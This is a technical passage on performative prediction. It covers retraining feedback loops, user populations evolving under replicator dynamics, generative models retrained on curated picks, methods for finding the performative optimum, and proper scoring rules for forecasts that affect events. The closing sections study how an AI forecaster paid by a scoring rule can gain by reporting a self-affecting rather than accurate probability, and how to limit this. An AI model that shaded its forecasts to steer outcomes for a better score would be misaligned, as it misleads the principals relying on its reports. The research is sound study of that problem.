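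Retraining can fail to minimise the performative risk even when the stable and the optimal forecast are the same. Suppose the variance is constant and the average outcome changes by b for each unit added to the forecast. The performative risk is then lowest at the stable forecast and rises with distance from it. Retraining in small steps lowers the risk if b is below 1 and raises it if b is above 1. In the video example, b = 3 and the forecast of −0.05 is both stable and optimal. Small-step retraining from any other forecast raises the average loss in every round until the forecast reaches a limit on its permitted values.

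## Two feedback loops that do maximise something

In many of the examples so far, retraining raised the loss that the operator wanted to lower. Two loops behave better because the data respond to the model in a way that increases a single quantity. In one, people leave a service that predicts badly for them, and the operator retrains on those who remain. In the other, people pick their favourites from a generative model's outputs, and the developer trains the next model on those picks. Both loops follow a rule that biologists use for natural selection.

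### Users who follow accuracy

In *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2025) study a service whose users belong to separate groups. Each group k has a fixed distribution of examples and a share pₖ of the users, so the training data mix the groups in those proportions. The model changes only the size of each group, because satisfied users invite friends and dissatisfied ones leave. The next mixture depends on the current one as well as on the model, so the loop has memory.

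A group's fitness, Fₖ, is the average accuracy that its members get from a classifier trained on the current mixture. The standard rule for turning fitness into growth is the replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker published in 1978. For separate rounds it reads

$$p_k' = p_k\,\frac{F_k}{\bar F}, \qquad \bar F = \sum_j p_j F_j$$

If group A has 60% of the users and an accuracy of 0.9, while the average is 0.8, its share grows to 0.6 × 0.9/0.8 = 67.5%. A group with no members stays at zero, however accurate the model would be for it. The step-size rule that Avramopoulos studies instead multiplies each share by (1 + αFₖ)/(1 + αF̄), so users can react more slowly or more quickly. Saig and Rosenfeld's theorems cover any rule under which growth correlates positively with accuracy and a mixture stops changing once no group, present or absent, has a higher accuracy than the groups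 present.

Suppose the users of a dictation service each have one of two accents, A and B. Its model has a single setting θ between 0 and 1. Accuracy is 0.9 − 0.4(1 − θ)² for A and 0.9 − 0.4θ² for B, so it is highest for A at θ = 1 and for B at θ = 0. If A's share of the users is p, the setting with the highest average accuracy is θ = p.

Suppose the operator trains the model only once, when A has 60% of the users. Accuracy then stays at 83.6% for A and 75.6% for B. A's share grows until B is gone, and average accuracy rises from 80.4% to 83.6% although the model does not change. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion, in which even a slight advantage lets one species displace others competing for the same resource.

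If the operator retrains every round instead, the replicator equation gives:

| Round | A's share | Accuracy for A | Accuracy for B | Average over current users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 83.6% | 75.6% | 80.4% |
| 5 | 77% | 87.9% | 66.3% | 82.9% |
| 10 | 96% | 89.9% | 53.2% | 88.4% |
| Limit | 100% | 90% | 50% | 90% |

Each refit favours A a little more, because A supplies more of the data, and the better service brings in more A speakers.

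### Why the average accuracy is a potential

The proof by Saig and Rosenfeld starts from a single fixed classifier. Its average accuracy is pF_A + (1 − p)F_B, which is a straight line in p with slope F_A − F_B. Another classifier gives another line. An operator who always deploys the best classifier gets the highest line at each p, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines is convex, meaning that it never bends downwards. In the dictation example the edge is

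$$V(p) = 0.9 - 0.4\,p(1-p)$$

At each p, this curve has the same slope as the line that touches it there, F_A − F_B, which is 0.4(2p − 1) in the example. A's share grows when this difference is positive and shrinks when it is negative, so the users always move uphill on V. The average accuracy is therefore a potential for the mixture, with the sign reversed because the population climbs it. The proof assumes that the accuracies change smoothly with the mixture.

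A convex curve peaks at the ends of its range. With more than two groups, the peaks are at the corners, where a single group makes up the whole population. Every stable outcome is therefore a population with one group. An even split of A and B is also an equilibrium, since both get 80%, but it is at the curve's lowest point, so even the smallest surplus of one accent grows until only that accent remains.

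The population moves to a local maximum of average accuracy, which need not be the highest one. If the accuracy for B were 0.95 − 0.4θ², a service with only B speakers would reach 95%. Average accuracy would then be lowest at p = 0.5625, so a service that started with 60% A speakers would still lose all its B speakers and end at 90%.

### When groups can coexist

The theorem requires a trainer who maximises accuracy. In practice, she minimises a surrogate loss on a finite sample, and Saig and Rosenfeld show three ways this can let groups coexist.

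The first loop comes from the substitute loss that trainers often use in place of accuracy. Accuracy changes in jumps as the cut-off passes each example, so they train on a smoother loss such as the hinge loss, which penalises an error more heavily the farther it lies from the cut-off. With a strong penalty on the model's weights, this loss shifts the cut-off against the rarer class. Suppose a feature x runs from −1 to 1 and the right answer is "yes" when x is positive. Three quarters of group A are "no" cases, and group B is A's mirror image, with three quarters "yes". A model trained on either group alone has a misplaced cut-off. In an even mixture the two biases cancel, and the model classifies everyone correctly.

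That mixture is also stable. If A grows slightly, the cut-off moves up, say to 0.05, and the model misclassifies the "yes" cases between 0 and 0.05. Group A has many cases there and group B has few, so the errors affect 2.4% of A and 0.2% of B, and A shrinks again. The outcome depends on the strength of the penalty. In a numerical version, a penalty of 10 made coexistence unstable, a penalty of 100 made it the only stable outcome, and a penalty of 1,000 let the population end with either group alone or with both.

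Memorisation can have a similar effect. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new case the label of the most similar training example, even if that label is wrong. Suppose 80% of group A belong to a "yes" cluster, where a fifth of their labels are wrong, and 20% to a "no" cluster, where their labels are all correct. Group B is the reverse, with 80% in the "no" cluster, where a fifth of their labels are wrong, and 20% in the "yes" cluster, where their labels are all correct. A classifier trained on A alone is right for 74.4% of A but would be right for 80% of B, because most of B falls in the cluster where A's labels are correct. A few B users can therefore invade, and the population moves to an even mixture in which the classifier is right for 73.1% of each group. Average accuracy falls along the way, so it is no longer the potential.

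Saig and Rosenfeld found stable coexistence with a neural network too. They split MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, into one group with mostly even digits and one with mostly odd digits, and mislabelled a fifth of the images of each group's common digits. The network reached 98.7% accuracy on its training data, so it had memorised most of the wrong labels. The only equilibrium was a stable mixture of the two groups, with 80.4% accuracy on new images, where the wrong labels limited accuracy to 84%.

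When data is scarce, a mixture of groups can be better for everyone without being stable. In their example, one class in each group is spread out and the other sits at a single point, with the roles swapped between the groups. A classifier trained on 50 examples from one group has an expected error of at least 0.25%. With 50 examples from an even mixture, the expected error is at most about one in a million, because each group gives precise information about the side of the cut-off that the other leaves uncertain. Their proof does not establish stability, and they suspect that sampling effects alone rarely produce it.

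The same pattern appeared in their experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. One group consisted of the original images and the other of their mirror images. A network trained on either group alone reached 92.6% accuracy on that group, and one trained on an even mixture reached 93.5% on both. The mixture was nevertheless unstable because whichever group supplied more of the data got the higher accuracy, so without intervention the simulated population moved away from this better outcome.

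An operator who knows how her users respond can prevent this by training as if the population were on the opposite side of the target mixture. If the target is an even split and A has grown to 60%, she trains as if A had 40%, giving each A example a weight of 2/3 and each B example a weight of 1.5. In the dictation service, accuracy is then 75.6% for A and 83.6% for B, so A shrinks back. Saig and Rosenfeld show that this method makes an unstable mixture of all groups stable when the classifier is optimal. It also worked in their CIFAR-10 simulation, where both groups gained from staying together. In the dictation service, however, it would hold accuracy at 80%, the lowest point of V.

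Saig and Rosenfeld measured the accuracy of real networks for a range of mixtures, then simulated the growth of the groups with the replicator equation. No users were involved. The experiments therefore support the claim that accuracy depends on the mixture in these ways, but two assumptions remain: that people join and leave accordingly, and that users divide into groups that never overlap.

### Models trained on the outputs people choose

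Popular image generators show four pictures for each prompt and let the user choose one to enlarge. JourneyDB, a public data set, contains pictures that Midjourney users chose this way. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) study what happens if developers keep training on the pictures users choose.

In their model, the current generator Pₜ produces K outputs, x₁ to x_K, and a person picks xᵢ with probability w(xᵢ)/(w(x₁) + … + w(x_K)). The number w(x) measures the appeal of x, and its logarithm is the reward. The developer then fits the next generator to the picks. She never sees the rewards or the rejected outputs. When K is very large, the update is

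$$P_{t+1}(x) = P_t(x)\,\frac{w(x)}{\mathbb{E}_{P_t}\,w}$$

This is the replicator equation, with kinds of output in place of groups and appeal in place of accuracy. Unlike accuracy, appeal (w) does not depend on what the generator currently produces. A kind of output gains share exactly when its appeal exceeds the current average, so w is what Metz and colleagues call an optimisation principle.

Suppose a generator makes watercolours, photographs and sketches, with an appeal of 3, 2 and 1:

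| Round | Watercolours | Photographs | Sketches | Average appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 1.80 |
| 1 | 33% | 44% | 22% | 2.11 |
| 3 | 60% | 36% | 4% | 2.56 |
| 10 | 97% | 3% | under 0.01% | 2.97 |

Photographs gain share at first because they are better than the average picture. Once the average passes 2, their share falls, even though people like them as much as before.

The new average is E[w²]/E[w], which equals the old average plus the variance of w divided by the old average. In the first round, the variance is 0.56 and the average is 1.8, so the average rises by 0.31. It keeps rising as long as the outputs differ in appeal, and each rise reduces that difference. Ferbach and colleagues prove that for any K of at least 2, the average climbs to the highest appeal the first generator could produce, and the variance falls to zero.

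A small K slows this down, because no output's share can grow by more than a factor of K in a round. With two pictures to choose from, the share of watercolours grows from 20% to 25.6% in the first round instead of 33%. Outputs with equal appeal keep their relative proportions, so the most appealing outputs, which are all that remain in the end, are mixed as they were in the first generator.

The result is closely linked to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which tunes a model towards outputs that people prefer. RLHF maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, which measures how far the new distribution has moved. Ferbach and colleagues show that t rounds of retraining on picks, with K very large, give the same model as RLHF with β = 1/t. The penalty for moving away from the original model therefore weakens with every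 round.

Their experiments used a trained classifier as the chooser. A generator trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs produced 50,000 images in each round, of which they kept 2,500 by simulated choice. When the reward was the classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the generator made almost nothing but aeroplanes after ten rounds. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it judged most likely. This reward does not specify a class, but the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and the proportions of the ten classes became more and more unequal. Individual images did not clearly get worse, and the gap between generated and real images, by a standard measure, grew mainly because the classes were out of balance.

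When each round's training set included two real photographs for every generated one, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose before levelling off. In the table's example, if half of each training set comes from the original generator, the shares settle at 35% watercolours, 38% photographs and 26% sketches, with an average appeal of 2.09.

### Curators who disagree

Ferbach and colleagues assume that every chooser has the same tastes. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, allow tastes to differ and find that the loop then maximises an average of the choosers' w. A style that a fifth of choosers rate at 10 and the rest at 1 averages 2.8, so it loses to a style that everyone rates at 3.

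They also show that without outside data the end point is sensitive to small differences in appeal. If two styles each have an appeal of 3 and half the output, both survive. If the appeal of one rises to 3.1, it will have 99% of the output after about 140 rounds. Mixing in data from a fixed reference source removes this sensitivity. Their guarantee requires the reference share to exceed 1 − 1/K, which is three quarters when users choose among four pictures.

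Some choosers may be careless or hostile. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, prove that the average appeal to ordinary users still rises if the other choosers' ratings correlate positively with those of ordinary users. If the correlation is negative, the rise is no longer guaranteed, and real data alone may not restore the guarantee. In the example above, if hostile choosers reverse the ratings of watercolours and sketches, the average appeal falls in the first round when they make up more than about 55% of the choosers.

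*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proposes to preserve variety by alternating between two conflicting rewards. Under the large-K update, two rounds multiply each share by the product of the two appeals. A style rated 3 and then 1 would stay level with one rated 1 and then 3, but a style rated 2 in both rounds would displace them, because its product is 4 and theirs is 3. Alternation therefore protects variety in this simple model only if the rewards offset each other closely.

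Image generators tuned directly on a reward have shown a similar loss of variety. *ReNFT* (2026) reports that variety among pictures generated for the same prompt fell from 0.242 to 0.119 under one reward and from 0.339 to 0.149 under another. A repair step then raised variety by 55–59% and lowered the reward by about 1%. These generators were not retrained on users' picks, so the result is only an analogy.

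### What the two loops have in common

In each round, the dictation service's operator refits the model, and then users join or leave. Refitting cannot lower average accuracy for the current users, and the change in users cannot lower it either, because the better-served group gains share. The average therefore rises every round until it settles, however quickly users react. In general, the data can respond to a new model in ways that raise the trainer's loss, which is why retraining could end at the worst available model.

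Avramopoulos describes a counterpart in biology. If both parties to every contest receive the same payoff, the evolutionarily stable strategies are exactly the strict local maxima of the average payoff. But in Hawk–Dove, the hawk gains at the dove's expense, and selection can lower the average.

The image generator's developer only copies what people pick, and the quantity that rises comes from their fixed tastes. The argument would fail if tastes depended on what was already common. Suppose people tire of styles they see often, so that a style's appeal is its original rating divided by its current share. The three styles would then move to 50%, 33% and 17% in one round and stay there.

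### Who and what drops out of the average

The dictation service reports its accuracy over the people who still use it. Of every 100 original users, 40 spoke with accent B. The reported figure rose to 90%, but on that original population the final model would be right 74% of the time, down from 80.4% at the start. No later data set contains the speakers who left, so retraining on current users cannot reveal the loss. The operator can detect it only if she keeps a sample of the early users to test on.

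A fairness audit would not find it either, because all groups still present at any equilibrium get the same accuracy, which satisfies a common criterion of fairness. Saig and Rosenfeld therefore ask whether a system that looks fair today does so because it drove some groups away earlier.

The average appeal of the pictures also doesn't measure their variety. After ten rounds it is 2.97 out of 3, but the chance that two pictures differ in style has fallen from 64% to 6%. When half of the training data comes from the original generator, that chance stays at 66%, but the average appeal reaches only 2.09. The average also depends on who chooses the pictures. Ferbach and colleagues note that the people who rated images for one widely used data set were mostly from rich, Western countries, and expect a similar bias in other collections of picked images.

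## Aiming for the optimum instead of the stable point

A bank that keeps retraining the coin's model ends at θ = 0.25, although θ = 1/3 has a lower loss. To find the better model, the bank has to know how default rates respond to its forecasts, and data from one deployed model cannot show this. Suppose the bank has only ever used θ = 0.2, and 74% of applicants with missed payments default, as do 26% of the others. Both figures depend only on μ + 0.2ε, which must be 0.24. Many pairs of μ and ε fit:

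| μ | ε | Default rates under θ = 0.2 | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | −0.2 | 74% and 26% | 0.2 |
| 0.24 | 0 | 74% and 26% | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 74% and 26% | 0.333 |

More loans under θ = 0.2 would not help the bank tell the three cases apart, because all three produce the same data. The bank must deploy at least one other model. If the model has many parameters, the bank must try many models or assume something about how people respond.

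### When the performative risk has a single valley

The search is much easier if the performative risk is convex, because a model that beats all its close neighbours is then optimal. A convex loss does not guarantee this. For a model with one parameter, the curvature of the performative risk has three parts:

$$\text{PR}''(\theta) = H + 2C + K$$

As before, H is the curvature of DPR(θ, φ) in the candidate φ, and C is its cross-derivative. K is the curvature in the deployed model θ with the candidate held fixed. H is at least γ and C is at least −εβ. If K is not negative, the total H + 2C + K is at least γ − 2εβ, so the risk is convex whenever ε is at most γ/(2β). This is half the threshold for retraining, because C appears twice in the total.

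Miller and colleagues prove this for any number of parameters. They call their condition on K mixture dominance. For any two models θ and θ′, any candidate φ and any share α between 0 and 1, it requires

$$\text{DPR}(\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta',\, \varphi) \;\le\; \alpha\,\text{DPR}(\theta,\varphi) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{DPR}(\theta',\varphi)$$

The left side is the candidate's loss on the data that an in-between model produces, and the right side is its loss on a mixture of the data that the two original models produce. The coin satisfies the condition with equality, as does any yes-or-no outcome whose probability is linear in the parameters. The coin's performative risk has curvature 2 − 4ε, which equals the theorem's lower bound.

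The country road that jams when the forecast is below one half violates the condition. Forecasts of 0.2 and 0.6 produce a jam and a clear road, respectively. A candidate forecast of 0 has a loss of 1 on the jam and 0 on the clear road, so its average loss on an equal mixture of the two outcomes is 0.5. The midpoint forecast of 0.4 produces a jam, which raises the candidate's loss to 1.

In some problems the performative risk is convex however strong the feedback is. Suppose the average outcome changes by b for each unit added to the forecast, the variance stays fixed, and the loss is squared. Then H is 2, C is −2b and K is 2b², so the curvature H + 2C + K equals 2(1 − b)², which is never negative. For the video site, where b = 3 and retraining diverges, the curvature is 8.

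Miller and colleagues extend this to location-scale families, in which deployment shifts and stretches draws from a fixed distribution by amounts linear in θ. If the loss also curves enough in the data, K is large enough to offset a negative C. In one of their examples, forecasts of a large election margin keep some voters at home, and the performative risk is convex however strong that effect is.

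Convexity does not guarantee that the stable model is good. Another of their examples resembles the price that becomes more erratic as forecasts rise. The outcome always averages μ, but its standard deviation is ε times the forecast. The stable forecast is μ and the optimal one is μ/(1 + ε²).

### Searching by trial

In the simplest method, the operator deploys two slightly different models, compares their losses, and moves towards the better one, without needing a model of the response. For the coin, θ = 0.2 has a loss of 0.194 and θ = 0.3 has a loss of 0.184, so the slope is about −0.1 and the bank should raise θ.

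Such comparisons need a lot of data. With 1,000 loans under each model, chance typically shifts the difference by about 0.01, as large as the difference itself. Miller and colleagues report that, for a model with d parameters, methods of this kind need on the order of d²/Δ² examples to get within Δ of the lowest risk. For ten parameters and a Δ of 0.01, that is a million examples, ignoring constants.

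A single deployment can tell the operator more than one number. She has the data that θ produced, so she can score every candidate φ on them. Going from those data to the data that φ would produce can change the loss of φ by at most L_zε‖θ − φ‖, as in the earlier bound on the distance between stable and optimal models. Hence

$$\text{PR}(\varphi) \;\ge\; \text{DPR}(\theta,\varphi) - L_z\,\varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\varphi\rVert$$

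If the right side exceeds the lowest performative risk she has measured, she can discard φ without deploying it.

Suppose the bank knows that L_z is 2 and ε is at most 0.2, and permits models from 0 to 1. It deploys 0.25, which has a loss of 0.1875. On the resulting data, the loss of a candidate model φ is higher by (φ − 0.25)², and the data's response to deploying φ can lower that loss by at most 0.4|φ − 0.25|. The bank can therefore rule out every model above 0.65. If it then deploys 0.45, it can use the new data to rule out every model above about 0.444. If the bank knew only a bound on how fast the performative risk changes with θ, it could not rule out any models from the first deployment alone.

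This method comes from *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*. Kehrenberg and colleagues class the method as a bandit algorithm, a type of algorithm that learns about options only by choosing them and tries to keep the total shortfall from inferior choices low. Neither the loss nor the performative risk has to be convex, but the method needs an upper bound on ε. If that bound is too low, the bank may discard the optimum. When feedback is strong, each deployment rules out little, and the number of deployments can grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

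### Fitting a model of the response

Miller and colleagues avoid much of this search by estimating how the data change with the model. They assume each observation has the form z = z₀ + Aθ, where z₀ is its value without the model's influence and A is an unknown matrix.

In the first stage, the learner deploys models with random parameters, records the data and estimates A by linear regression. She also deploys the model θ = 0 to collect examples of z₀. The second stage needs no further deployments. She simulates the response to any candidate θ by adding the estimated shift Aθ to each example of z₀, and picks the candidate with the lowest average loss.

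Two deployments are enough for the coin. With θ = 0, 70% of applicants with missed payments default, so μ is 0.2. With θ = 0.2, 74% do. The rate rose by 0.04 for a change of 0.2 in θ, so ε is 0.04/0.2 = 0.2. Putting both into the formula for the performative risk gives

$$\widehat{\text{PR}}(\theta) = \tfrac14 - 0.4\,\theta + 0.6\,\theta^2$$

which is lowest at 1/3. The bank reaches the optimum without ever having tried a model near it.

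With a finite sample, the distance between the two deployed models affects how accurately the bank can estimate ε. If each model scores 1,000 applicants, the standard error of ε is about 0.1. An estimate of 0.3 instead of 0.2 would lead the bank to deploy θ = 0.5, with a loss of 0.200, which is worse than the stable model's 0.1875. If the bank compares θ = 0 with θ = 0.5 instead, the standard error falls to about 0.04, and an error of that size in either direction gives a loss below 0.185. However, the bank must use a poor model while it collects the data for this better estimate.

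As with Hardt's decoding, a learner with ten parameters needs at least eleven deployments, unless people respond to something simpler. Kehrenberg and colleagues cite Izzo and colleagues' remark that few populations consist mostly of data scientists who react to a model's exact parameters. If applicants respond only to the approval rate, the bank needs to estimate only that response.

When A describes the response correctly, the two-stage method needs about d/Δ examples, which is 1,000 in the case where trial and error needed a million. This assumes that the data has about as many variables as the model.

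Miller and colleagues compared the methods on the simulated bank from earlier. With ε = 0.0001, the two-stage method converged after a few thousand examples, while the trial-and-error method had not fully converged after a million. Both ended with significantly higher accuracy than retraining. With ε = 100, far above the threshold for a convex risk, the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy. Retraining improved little after 10,000 examples, and the trial-and-error method did not work with any tuning. The simulation suits the two-stage method because the applicants shift their features by exactly the linear rule the method assumes.

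### Following the whole slope

Performative gradient descent, the method of Izzo and colleagues, updates the estimate of the response while the learner moves. It adds the missing second part of the slope to small-step retraining. The learner assumes that she knows the form of the data distribution, p(z; w), up to a summary w that depends on the model through an unknown function w = f(θ). For example, w could be the centres of several bell curves. The slope is then

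$$\nabla\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\!\left[\nabla\ell(z;\theta) + \ell(z;\theta)\,\frac{df}{d\theta}\,\frac{\partial \log p(z;w)}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=f(\theta)}\right]$$

The last factor shows which examples become more common as w rises, and multiplying it by the loss shows whether the model predicts those examples well. The learner can compute everything from current data except df/dθ, which she estimates by comparing w across recent deployments.

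For the coin, w is μ + εθ, and the outcome goes the way the forecast leans with probability ½ + w. The loss is (½ − θ)² in that case and (½ + θ)² otherwise, a difference of 2θ. The average loss therefore falls by 2θ per unit increase in w, so the second term is −2θ times df/dθ.

Suppose the bank starts at 0.2 and takes one ordinary small step to 0.22. The summary w goes from 0.24 to 0.244, so df/dθ is 0.004/0.02 = 0.2. With the full slope and a step size of 0.25, the next models are 0.254, 0.278 and 0.294. The sequence passes the stable model at 0.25 and converges to 1/3.

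Izzo and colleagues later extended the method to data that also depend on their own past values. Suppose default rates move halfway each round towards the level the current model will eventually cause. After a switch from θ = 0 to 0.2, the rate for applicants with missed payments is 72% in the first round, 73% in the second and eventually 74%. A bank that measures after one round would estimate ε as 0.1 and choose θ = 0.25. The extended method separately estimates how much this rate responds to the model (0.1 here) and to its own previous value (0.5). The bank can then estimate the long-run response, 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2, without waiting for the rates to settle.

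### When the model of the response is wrong

Real people may not respond linearly. Suppose default rates in the coin example follow the linear rule up to θ = 0.25 and then stop changing, because borrowers have no more room to react. The bank fits a straight line to deployments at 0 and 0.2 and chooses 1/3, the optimum under that line. It expects a loss of 0.1833 but gets 0.1944. The stable model, 0.25, is the true optimum here and would have given a loss of 0.1875. A third deployment at 0.5 would have revealed the error, because 75% of applicants with missed payments would have defaulted, compared with the 80% predicted by the line.

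Lin and Zrnic, as summarised by Kehrenberg and colleagues, analyse such plug-in methods. Suppose the estimated performative risk is within e of the true risk for every permitted model. The estimate may then be up to e too low for the model the bank chooses and up to e too high for the true optimum, so the bank's choice is at most 2e worse than the optimum. In the example, the estimate is off by at most 0.05 between θ = 0 and 0.5, so the bound is 0.1, while the actual shortfall is 0.007.

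They divide e into a statistical error, which shrinks as the sample grows, and a misspecification error, which remains if no model in the learner's family matches the true response. They argue that a roughly correct model of the response is often worth using because it makes the search much more efficient. As a safeguard, Xue and Sun propose choosing the predictive model with the lowest worst-case loss over all responses within a set distance of the estimated one. This loses some performance if the estimate was right.

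### One deployment with many predictions

The learner can sometimes vary her predictions within a single deployment. Kehrenberg and colleagues call it outcome performativity when people's features stay fixed and each person's outcome depends only on the prediction made about them. This applies to the Wisconsin schools that help pupils at risk of not graduating, as long as helping one pupil does not take help from another.

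A single fixed model gives the same prediction to every pupil with the same record, so its data cannot show what would have happened under a different prediction. If a school randomises some predictions, it can estimate the chance of graduating for each kind of pupil under each prediction. It can then choose the prediction with the lowest expected loss for each kind, without assuming a convex loss or a linear response. Michael Kim and Juan Perdomo identified conditions that allow such estimates without deliberate randomisation.

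The navigation company cannot use this method, because a driver's journey time depends on what the other drivers see.

### Measuring responses outside simulators

According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, real-world experiments are rare because a bank's applicants may take years to change their finances and reapply, and because deliberately deploying bad models can be expensive or unethical. In a simulated experiment, researchers choose the size of the effect themselves.

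Search engines are easier to study because people click within seconds. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss a 2024 experiment that used a browser extension to rearrange search results and measure how their order affects clicks. The quality of the pages stays the same while their positions change, so a difference in clicks comes from the ranking. In the video example, a similar experiment would measure b, the strength of promotion, separately from the quality of the videos. The search experiment does not show how website owners would change their pages in response to a new ranking, and we can learn little from it about lending or medicine.

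Outside changes can distort any such measurement. Suppose an economic downturn raises μ from 0.2 to 0.22 between the bank's two deployments. Under θ = 0.2, the default rate for applicants with missed payments is then 76% instead of 74%. The bank attributes the whole rise from 70% to its own model, estimates ε as 0.3 and deploys θ = 0.5, although the optimum is now 0.367. If the bank goes back to θ = 0 and sees 72% instead of 70%, it can tell that two points of the rise came from elsewhere. This check assumes that earlier deployments do not affect the current data. The bank can also avoid the distortion by using both models at once and assigning applicants to them at random, provided that applicants respond only to their own scores.

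### Lower loss from more predictable people

All these methods aim to lower the performative risk. But an operator can do that by making people easier to predict, which may not be good for them. In the self-defeating coin example, the optimal bank gives less help.

Miller and colleagues describe a more extreme case of this conflict, in which outcomes average exactly what the model predicts and their spread is proportional to the prediction. If the outcomes were exam scores, every model would be stable, because pupils would score on average what the model predicted. The performatively optimal model would predict zero for every pupil, and it would have a lower loss than any other model because every pupil would then score exactly zero.

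A school can face the same problem when its help works well. Suppose 40% of a group of pupils would graduate without help and 90% with it, and the school helps those it predicts will not graduate. If it predicts that the group will not graduate, they get help and the prediction is wrong for 90% of them. If it predicts that they will, they get no help and the prediction is wrong for 60%. Predicting graduation has the lower loss, but it leaves 60% of the group without a diploma. More effective help would further raise the loss from predicting that they will not graduate, which is the prediction that gets them help.

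In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, the objection is to steering. An operator who only retrains does not steer deliberately, because no refit takes the response to the model into account, but her model can still do harm. For example, the bank that retrains its model raises default rates by charging higher interest.

### Changing the objective or limiting the power to steer

Miller and colleagues reply that the loss function should weigh predictive accuracy against the model's effects on people. The methods above work for such objectives too. Once the school knows how each group responds to each prediction, it can maximise graduation minus the cost of help, rather than accuracy, and it would then help the group above. Retraining cannot do this, because it never estimates the response. The school must still decide what graduation is worth, and a private company may have no reason to include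 its users' interests in the loss function.

Another reply is to limit how far an operator can move people. Performative power is the average change in people's data that a firm can cause by choosing a different model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner propose it as evidence for antitrust investigations. Performative power also caps the gain from steering, because any improvement on a stable model must come from the data's response. If the data can move by at most P in earth mover's distance, the improvement is at most L_z·P. A company with many competitors may have a small P because users can go elsewhere, so it may gain little by steering. A dominant platform has no such limit unless a regulator imposes one.

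Competition between forecasters can have a similar effect. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* models a prediction market and shows that if each trader has little influence on the market's forecast, the equilibrium forecast is close to one that comes true.

### Paying for honest forecasts

In the same paper, Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues ask whether a better payment scheme could remove the incentive to steer. They are mainly concerned with AI systems that only make forecasts, but the theory also covers human experts. A proper scoring rule pays an expert for a probability forecast so that honesty maximises her expected payment, as long as the forecast does not affect the event. Negative squared loss is one example.

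If the forecast does affect the event, let f(p) be the true probability after the expert reports p. An honest report satisfies p = f(p), which makes it performatively stable. For two outcomes, let G(p) be the expected score when the expert reports p and p is the true probability. For a proper rule, G is convex and the expected score of any report is

$$G(p) + G'(p)\,\big(f(p)-p\big)$$

Setting its slope to zero gives the error of the best-paid report, if that report lies strictly between 0 and 1:

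$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\,\frac{G'(p)}{G''(p)}$$

f′ is the strength of the forecast's influence. Under squared loss the last ratio is p − ½, so the error grows as the forecast moves away from one half. For coin applicants with missed payments, f(p) is 0.6 + 0.2p. The forecast with the best expected score is therefore 83.3%, the same as the optimal coin model's, and the true rate at that forecast is 76.7%.

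The principal, who pays the expert, can shrink the error by choosing a rule for which G′/G″ is small everywhere. If G(p) = e^{Kp}, the ratio is 1/K. With K = 20, the forecast that pays the expert most for these applicants is 76.25% and the true rate is 75.25%, an error of one percentage point.

The drawback is that the stakes become very uneven. The expert's loss from a small misreport is proportional to G″, which is about 22,000 times as large at a forecast of 75% as at 25%. An expert would have little reason to work on forecasts in the lower range. The paper proves that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

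With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength. In simulations with five outcomes and randomly chosen responses, the highest-scoring report under a quadratic rule was an average distance of 0.10 from the true distribution, equivalent to moving about seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. Because the responses were random, this average does not show how much real forecasters would misreport.

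Honest forecasts can also differ greatly in their consequences. In one example, a newspaper forecasts the probability of a bank run, and readers' responses would make a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% accurate. An expert paid by squared loss likes 10% and 90% equally, and prefers both to 60%, because more certain events are easier to predict. Under the exponential rule, the expert prefers 90%, or 10% if the principal applies the rule to the probability of no run.

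Retraining can reach any of the three forecasts, depending on where it starts. Repeated refits from 55% end at 10%, and refits from 65% end at 90%. A principal who wants the bank to survive therefore has to care which accurate forecast she gets.

### Stable reports, optimal reports and decision theory

The paper links the two kinds of report to two theories of rational choice. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by its effects and holds fixed whatever the act does not cause. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by what one should expect to be true given that one performs it.

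An expert might regard the default rate as correlated with her report but not caused by it. Under causal decision theory, she holds her belief about the rate fixed while she chooses. If she expects to report 83.3%, she believes the rate will be 76.7%, so 76.7% looks like the better report. Once she expects to report 76.7%, she believes the rate will be 75.3%. She has no reason to change her mind only if she expects to report 75%. Philosophers call a choice ratifiable if it still looks best to someone who is sure she will make it, so the ratifiable reports are the stable ones.

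An evidential decision theorist instead compares whole scenarios, each made up of a report and the outcome probabilities that go with it. Reporting 83.3% goes with a lower expected loss than reporting 75%, so she chooses 83.3%, the performatively optimal report.

The link to causal decision theory depends on what the expert believes about her influence. When a bank's score sets the interest rate, the score causes some of the defaults. A causal decision theorist who knows this will count the change in defaults among the effects of her report, so she too will choose 83.3%.
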